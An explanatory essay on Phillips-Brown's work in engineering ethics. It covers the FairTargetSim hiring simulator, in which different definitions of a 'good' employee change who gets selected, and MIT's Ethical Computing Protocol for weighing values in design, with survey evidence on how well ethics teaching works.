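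The same problem affects Elon Musk's 2022 statement that Twitter must be politically neutral to deserve public trust. Phillips-Brown quotes the statement without applying the distinction to it, but the distinction would apply here too. Even if Twitter kept its owner's politics out of its feed, a decision to favour popular posts over recent ones might still help one party more than another.

### Weighing the traits of a "good" employee

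Hiring software raises the same issue. Suppose its aim is to rank applicants by qualification. An employer could let social justice override that aim and rank some applicants above better-qualified ones. Or the employer could use social justice to supplement the aim, favouring some applicants only when qualifications are tied or incomparable. Phillips-Brown treats these as two kinds of affirmative action that need separate moral arguments. But even an employer who ignores race and gender has to decide how much each aspect of being qualified should count, and some weightings will disadvantage some groups.

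The simulator FairTargetSim lets people try this for themselves. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025; the first two are joint first authors) describes the simulator, which imitates a common type of hiring software based on psychological tests. With the real software, an employer picks current employees it considers good, and they play games that test their thinking. A model then looks for applicants with similar results.

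FairTargetSim replaces the employer's choice with the user's. It uses real people's results on eleven tests, which Gala and colleagues grouped into five traits.

| Trait | Number of tests | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 | Repeat a sequence forwards, repeat one backwards, and recall a list of words both straight away and later |
| Speed of processing information | 3 | Match digits to symbols, and join up scattered items in the right order (an easier and a harder version) |
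| Reasoning | 2 | Solve problems in arithmetic and in grammar |
| Attention | 1 | Watch for more than one thing at a time |
| Behavioural restraint | 1 | Respond to one signal and hold back at another |

The user sets five sliders to say how important each trait is in a good employee, and then sets them again to make a second definition. For each definition, the program does the following:

1. It calculates a weighted average of each person's test scores.
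2. It labels everyone in the bottom 85% as 0, meaning not a good employee.
3. It draws 100 people at random from the top 15% and labels them 1, meaning good. Everyone else in the top 15% gets a 0.
4. It gives the 100 people weights that fall in a straight line from 0.99 for the highest scorer to 0.01 for the lowest.
5. It trains a support vector machine, a standard type of model that looks for a boundary between two classes, on these labels.

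Suppose one person scores 80 on memory and reasoning, 50 on speed and attention, and 60 on restraint. Another scores 55 on memory and reasoning, 85 on speed, 80 on attention and 60 on restraint. If memory and reasoning each count for 35% and the other traits for 10%, the first person averages 72 and the second 61. If speed and attention each count for 35% instead, the first averages 57 and the second about 75. With a cut-off of 70 in both cases, only the first person could be a "good" employee under one definition, and only the second under the other. (These scores and the cut-off are invented.)

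The formula for the weights in step 4, in a slightly simpler form than the one Gala and colleagues print, is

f(x) = 0.99 − 0.98 × (x − 1) / (n − 1)

where x is a person's rank among those drawn and n is the number drawn. With n = 100, rank 1 gets 0.99, rank 50 gets about 0.505 and rank 100 gets 0.01. The top 50 people therefore carry about three-quarters of the total weight, so the highest scorers do most to shape what the model looks for.

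FairTargetSim then compares the two models. Some charts show the share of each group that each model selects, by gender, age, education and nationality. The data don't cover race or disability, which matter a great deal in disputes about hiring. Other charts compare how accurate the models are for different groups, using measures such as the true positive rate, and a table shows how particular applicants fare under each model.

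Gala and colleagues call the differences "stark" and say that changing the definition often greatly changes who gets selected. In one of their examples, the median of the scores that go into the models is about 0.57 for American candidates in model A and 0.63 in model B. The sliders therefore change how a group scores, but these medians aren't enough to work out how many Americans each model would select, because that also depends on how everyone else scores.

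They support the claim with example charts but do not report how often large differences appear across many slider settings. Part of the difference between two models could also come from which 100 people the program randomly picked in step 3. Someone could check this by running the same definition several times with new draws.

The error rates also need careful interpretation, because a true positive rate depends on who counts as "good", and the user has defined that differently for each model. A model could treat men and women equally by one definition and unequally by the other. An audit that took the finished model's target variable for granted would miss this. Gala and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, FairTargetSim is the only tool of its kind that deals with how the target variable is defined.

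### Limits and advice for employers

FairTargetSim is a demonstration with no supporting user study. Its labels come from the same test scores that the models learn from, so the models mostly recover the user's own formula, with some randomness added. The simulator can show that two definitions of "good" favour different people, but not that either definition identifies people who do the job well.

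Real systems use employers' judgements instead, because employers identify good employees rather than good cognitive traits. Those judgements can introduce biases that the sliders leave out, such as a manager's preference for people with a background similar to their own. Gala and colleagues could not include these biases because they had no access to real employers' target variables, but a company could run the simulator with its own data.

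They advise employers to build several definitions of "good" and compare the results. An employer could combine several managers' opinions of who is good, or several measures of performance, and weight them differently. If one definition shuts out far more women than another that seems equally sensible, the employer would find out before using it.

This works best when the measures have different faults. If a company has been slow to promote women, years until promotion will count against them, and so may the opinions of the managers who made those decisions. Reweighting these two measures would not help much, because both contain the same bias. The employer would need a measure that does not depend on those managers, and for some jobs it may not have one.

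## Working through the ethics of a design and teaching engineers to do it

FairTargetSim covers one design choice, how to define a "good" employee. An engineer building a whole product makes many such choices, most of which have no simulator. The Ethical Computing Protocol, which Phillips-Brown wrote with Jaques, covers the whole design and is accompanied by a view about what engineers need to learn.

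### Ethics as a skill

In their 2020 interview with MIT News, Boulicault and Phillips-Brown criticise the ethics sections that some engineering textbooks include. These typically contain case studies of disasters, such as the space shuttle Challenger, and short extracts from moral philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant. Boulicault and Phillips-Brown think this material is too far from what engineers do when they make things. Students and instructors told them that they felt alienated from the case studies and couldn't always see the link to their own work. Moral theory is abstract, and it is often unclear how an engineer should apply it.

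Case studies of disasters have another weakness, which does not come up in the interview. The student knows which warnings mattered because she already knows that the shuttle broke apart, whereas an engineer choosing a default setting has to decide without knowing the outcome.

Boulicault and Phillips-Brown would rather teach ethics as a set of skills, which they compare to Aristotle's *techné*, or practical know-how. The skills apply to small decisions in a laboratory or a start-up meeting and to large ones, such as whether to take industry funding.

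In *Ethics in AI Education* (2020), a University of Oxford seminar with Helena Webb and Max Van Kleek of the computer science department, Phillips-Brown said he wanted students to graduate "ready, willing and able" to engineer ethically. Able students can identify, address and talk about the ethical side of their work, and ready and willing students are motivated to do so. Graduates need both the ability and the motivation for their knowledge of ethics to make a difference.

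He illustrated how to teach this ability with Software Studio, an MIT course in which students build a toy version of Twitter called Fritter. Along with solving programming problems, they explain how they would design Fritter if their only goal were to get children addicted to it. In other exercises, they consider how to shut out people who are bad with technology, or how to stop disinformation. Students learn from these exercises which features produce which effects.

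Peter Millican, who chaired the seminar, objected that some students might think an addictive design was cool, and that a course that neglects moral philosophy might give them no reason to care. Phillips-Brown agreed that the skill can be used for good or harm, but said it helps with unintended harms, because designers often don't see what a feature could do. Motivation needs separate work, and he thought teachers should use whatever interests their students, including moral theory. One of his MIT classes taught applied philosophy and no design method, yet some engineering students left it more excited about ethical engineering.

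Webb and Van Kleek had taught moral theories in a compulsory first-year course at Oxford. Webb thought the students engaged with the theories, partly because they already used similar arguments with their friends. Phillips-Brown's disagreement with the traditional approach is therefore narrower than the MIT interview suggests. He thinks theory can motivate students and sharpen their moral reasoning but should not be the focus of an engineer's training.

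### The steps of the protocol

Booth and colleagues take students through five steps before they build anything. The running example in their slides is an app that identifies and notifies people who have been near someone with COVID-19.

The designer starts by envisioning possible futures. In an optimistic one from the slides, the country has no COVID-19 cases within two months of the app's release, and the government voluntarily stops collecting data. The class also imagined a future in which the app puts protesters and whistleblowers at risk, because tracing one person can lead to others, and another in which users underestimate their exposure and take more risks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Protocol Assignment* (2025), from a later course, adds a question about "domain-hopping" uses, in which a technology is used in a field it was not meant for.

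Designers can easily stop at the nearest effects, so Jaques sorts changes into layers in *Moral Lenses*, a text for MIT students. Her example is an app that performs routine medical check-ups. The first layer is the designer's own team and company, which might now be able to sell shares to the public. The second includes competitors and users, among them people with poor access to medical care who can now get a check-up. The outer layers include whole industries and the economy. Medical practices might employ fewer doctors, and insurers might insist on the app instead of an appointment. For each change, the designer asks how it would affect the other layers.

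The next step is to identify stakeholders, which the protocol defines as anyone or anything that can affect or be affected by the project. Software designers usually use the term more narrowly. Serena Booth gives the example of Uber in *Making Ethical Decisions in Software Design*, MIT OpenCourseWare's Chalk Radio episode about the course. A designer might think only of drivers and passengers, but the protocol also counts the traditional taxi drivers whom Uber undercuts. Subgroups matter too, such as people without smartphones or with poor connections. One list from the class includes the coronavirus, with a question mark.

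A definition this broad could make the task endless. Booth accepts that nobody can think of every stakeholder, and according to the slides, designers are not responsible for everything. They need the wide view to know what the ethical issues are before deciding which to act on. The 2025 assignment requires at least ten stakeholders.

To identify the values at play, the designer looks at the effects on stakeholders through three "lenses":

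- The outcome lens shows how things turn out better or worse for them.
- The process lens shows how the project treats them along the way, including whether they know what is happening and consent to it.
- The structure lens shows how outcomes and treatment differ between groups.

Jaques's medical app shows why one lens is not enough. Suppose the app secretly monitors people through their phones and smart speakers. It may catch diseases early, which is a good outcome, but the process is bad because people should decide what medical care they get. If insurers force only their poorer customers to use it, the structure lens reveals a harm that might not show up in the average patient's health. At Oxford, Phillips-Brown said that computing students at MIT often think only about consequences. The lenses are a way to get them to consider process and structure too, without teaching them Kant.

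Jaques has a fourth lens, character, for considering whether a project shows virtues such as generosity or vices such as greed. The 2020 slides leave it out but include a question for students about what is missing from the other three.

Designers then look for value-laden choices. They can work forward from a known choice by tracing its effects. One group in the class compared GPS, which works anywhere in the world but collects much more data, with Bluetooth, which gives more confidence that two people were close together. Designers can also work backward from an imagined future by asking which choices would lead to it. In one future, the app raises so many false alarms that everyone stops using it. The choice of how the app finds out who is infected could lead to that outcome.

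### Choosing how the app identifies cases

The slides work through this choice in full, comparing three options. The last relies on research into signs of COVID-19 in people's speech.

| Option | Values it promotes | Values it demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Users report that they are infected, without proof | Structure: nobody has to see a doctor. Process: it is entirely transparent. | Outcome: pranksters can abuse it. |
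| Users need a doctor's authorisation | Outcome: it gives the fewest false positives. | Structure: it is harder to use. Process: it compromises privacy. |
| The app monitors users' voices | Outcome: it finds the most cases. | Process: users did not consent to this data collection. Structure: the model uses only English data. |

The choice in the slides is the second option, in which users get an authorisation code from their doctor. The reasons given are that a code stops people from forcing others into needless isolation and that users consent to it, which they would not do with voice monitoring. The slides also list two drawbacks. Fewer people will report an infection, because seeing a doctor in the United States takes money and a feeling of security. Users also lose some privacy, since the code links them to a particular visit.

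This states the drawbacks clearly but doesn't explain why the benefits outweigh them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users are infected and each has exposed ten people. If the app requires no proof, 900 of them report their infection, but 200 pranksters file false reports that trigger ten alerts each. If it requires codes, 600 infected users report and no pranksters do. Codes then spare 2,000 people a false alarm but leave 3,000 more exposed people without a warning. Since the app is meant to warn people who have been exposed, this favours dropping the codes, unless false alarms make people ignore the app. Anyone who still prefers codes has to say how much a needless isolation matters compared with a missed warning.

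Here the 2025 assignment also requires students to think about how to justify a choice to the people it makes worst off. For the authorisation code, these might be infected people who can't afford a doctor, and the people they expose. Preventing pranks is a weak justification to offer them. A designer who took their objection seriously might look for another option, such as free test centres that issue codes.

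After choosing, the designer builds the product and faces more choices. One in the slides, whether the app should notify people immediately, looks like a technical detail. An instant alert might help someone isolate sooner, but it could also reveal who was infected if the user had met only one person that day.

### What the protocol is not for

The slides list three goals: making more informed decisions, assessing priorities and compromising, and avoiding thoughtless blunders. Next to these they list what appear to be three misuses of the protocol: justifying decisions already made, searching for a simple "right" answer, and replacing participatory design, in which people who will use or live with a technology help to design it.

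A team could easily fill in the table after making its decision. The rejected options would then tend to look silly, and the analysis would never change the design. Jaques tells designers to revise the project and repeat the process until no further changes seem necessary. She adds that it may be best not to do the project, and the slides also end by reminding students to ask whether they should build the thing. If a team has used the protocol on many projects without changing or dropping any of them, it is probably using the protocol to defend decisions it has already made.

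Participatory design is hard to replace. In five minutes, MIT students could list homeless people, the elderly and essential workers as stakeholders, but they could only guess what those people would say about the app. Jaques advises designers to ask them. When the Oxford panel had to name a design that had gone well, Phillips-Brown chose Make the Breast Pump Not Suck, an MIT project. Users described their experiences and needs, which led to a new prototype.

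The warning against a simple right answer also applies to teaching. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites earlier research which found that ethics education focused on compliance, as if each problem had one correct answer. Daniel Jackson, the computer scientist who taught Software Studio with Booth, said on Chalk Radio that the course never treats one ethical evaluation as the correct one. He thinks teachers can still recognise a competent analysis by how far-reaching, balanced and deep it is. That seems right for most choices in a student project, though some answers to the Fritter questions would be wrong in any real product.

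### Use at MIT and elsewhere

Phillips-Brown, Boulicault, Jaques and Jim Magarian began piloting the skills-based approach in 2018, in MIT's New Engineering Education Transformation. Students in that programme spend a year building something, such as an autonomous drone or a "microchip" of living cells that simulates the human gut. In a workshop, the four gave students a step-by-step guide to the ethical and political side of their projects. Boulicault and Phillips-Brown still called the work exploratory in 2020. One early finding was that students took ethics more seriously when their professors said why they themselves cared about it.

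Jaques and Phillips-Brown also taught the protocol with Edmond Awad in a short January course, according to the Jain Family Institute's *Workshop in Ethical Engineering*. By November 2020, Phillips-Brown's team had put ethics material into at least a dozen MIT classes. In Software Studio that autumn, students first answered ethical questions about small assignments, then used the protocol in their own team projects. The analysis counted towards their grade, which Booth thought made them take part more fully. She also thought the exercise was limited, because student software rarely leaves the classroom and a bad decision harms nobody.

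The summer course Experiential Ethics deals more directly with students' real work. Phillips-Brown and his colleagues piloted it in 2020 with 70 students, who met in groups of about five and discussed their own internships and research. One student who was working at a tax law firm wrote about racial inequality in the US tax system. The course still used the protocol in summer 2025, when each group picked a technology and went through the five steps in the role of its designer.

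Teachers elsewhere have adapted the method to their own courses. In spring 2023, a computing course at UMass applied a modified version of the five steps to software that reads students' emotions. The course then used ethical frameworks to decide which values to consider and how to balance them, which brought back some of the moral theory that Phillips-Brown had played down.

### Evidence on attitudes and conduct

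The best way to test the protocol would be to compare what engineers do at work with and without it. The studies below are about other courses, so they are only indirect evidence.

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) tested modules at Northeastern University that took one or two class sessions and also covered stakeholders and conflicts of value. In autumn 2021, 189 students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 before and after the modules.

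| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident that I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

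The last statement was a check, because an ethics class should not change how students remember choosing their degree. Its score still rose by 0.08, as much as the second statement's and slightly more than the fourth's. Only the changes in the first and third were significantly larger than that. Students learned to see values in design, the main thing the protocol teaches. But the study had no control group, and Kopec and colleagues say they would have to follow students into the workforce to judge the programme's effects on society. They also doubt whether their results carry over to similar programmes, such as MIT's.

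The effects may also fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies by Horton and others of first-year computing students. One ethics module raised students' reported interest in ethics and confidence in dealing with it. More modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further, and scores dropped between semesters until another module restored them. This fits Phillips-Brown's warning at Oxford that ethical skill, like engineering skill, takes time to develop.

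*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had completed ethics courses scored higher on measures of personal effectiveness and system responsiveness, after controlling for demographics. But the scores measure only attitudes, and students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to take the courses.

Abdalla and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by asking 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from institutions that required some ethics teaching. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01. The researchers also identified respondents who had applied to companies involved in things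 they said concerned them, and gave them examples of that involvement. Only 55% said this made them less likely to apply.

Many offered a justification, such as that somebody else would do the job anyway, that every large company does such things, or that it would depend on which team they joined. Their answers show that people can take an ethics course and still set ethics aside when a salary is at stake. But there was no comparison group without ethics teaching, so we can't conclude that the teaching fails. Respondents might have cared even less without it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested whether ethics teaching in theory of computing courses carries over even to students' later technical courses.

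### Business incentives

A designer can finish the protocol, find the better option and then hear from a manager that it would cost too much. Susan Silbey, a sociologist who was then chair of MIT's faculty, argued in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2018) that ethics courses neglect such pressures because they treat misconduct as the bad choices of a few "rotten apples". People call for this kind of training after each scandal, she wrote. She drew on the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, who held that people learn wrongdoing from those around them, much as they learn anything else. Engineers likewise copy what their colleagues accept and reward. Silbey wanted students to study how organisations, funding and incentives shape the choices people have.

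The protocol is partly open to this criticism, because students using it imagine that the design is theirs to choose. In the contact-tracing example, nobody asks who pays for the app or what they want from it. But the lecture begins with business pressure, using a scenario invented by Abeba Birhane in which Change.org is losing users and a manager asks an engineer to build a site that looks like the government's petition page. Students choose among responses that include building it happily, resigning, leaking the story, and staying to organise with colleagues. According to the slides, thinking about values now, with less pressure and stress, leads to better decisions later.

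When someone in the Oxford audience said that incentives and corporate culture were really to blame, Phillips-Brown replied that students should learn about them, including Facebook's duty to make money for its shareholders. He also wanted students to see that these forces don't determine everything, because the way people set up a team makes a difference. He said that how to keep graduates from giving in to these forces was a really hard question. Teaching students about them helps engineers understand the pressure they are under, but it does not reduce that pressure.

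An engineer who can't change a company's incentives may still be able to persuade colleagues. Phillips-Brown described an exercise in which students write a Facebook post explaining a design decision to a group it harms, and then reply as a member of that group. This is good practice for meetings where a design decision is still open. Webb was more doubtful that argument alone would work, and thought companies would change when a lack of diversity cost them money.

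MIT's *Ethical Software Engineering* (2021), a reading for another programming course, combines Jaques's lenses with Silbey's criticism. According to the reading, harmful systems usually come from organisations with no structure for raising ethical questions, not from a single villain. It suggests that job applicants ask an interviewer whether the company has ever changed a planned feature for ethical reasons. That could put some pressure on employers, but only from applicants who are in a position to turn a job down, and several of the people Abdalla and colleagues surveyed felt they were not.

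In the same survey, 22% of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the general view in their field. Some of the gap may come from who chose to answer, since people who complete unpaid surveys are often more socially engaged. If the gap is real, and Silbey is right that engineers take their norms from one another, many engineers may be keeping quiet because they wrongly believe their colleagues don't care.
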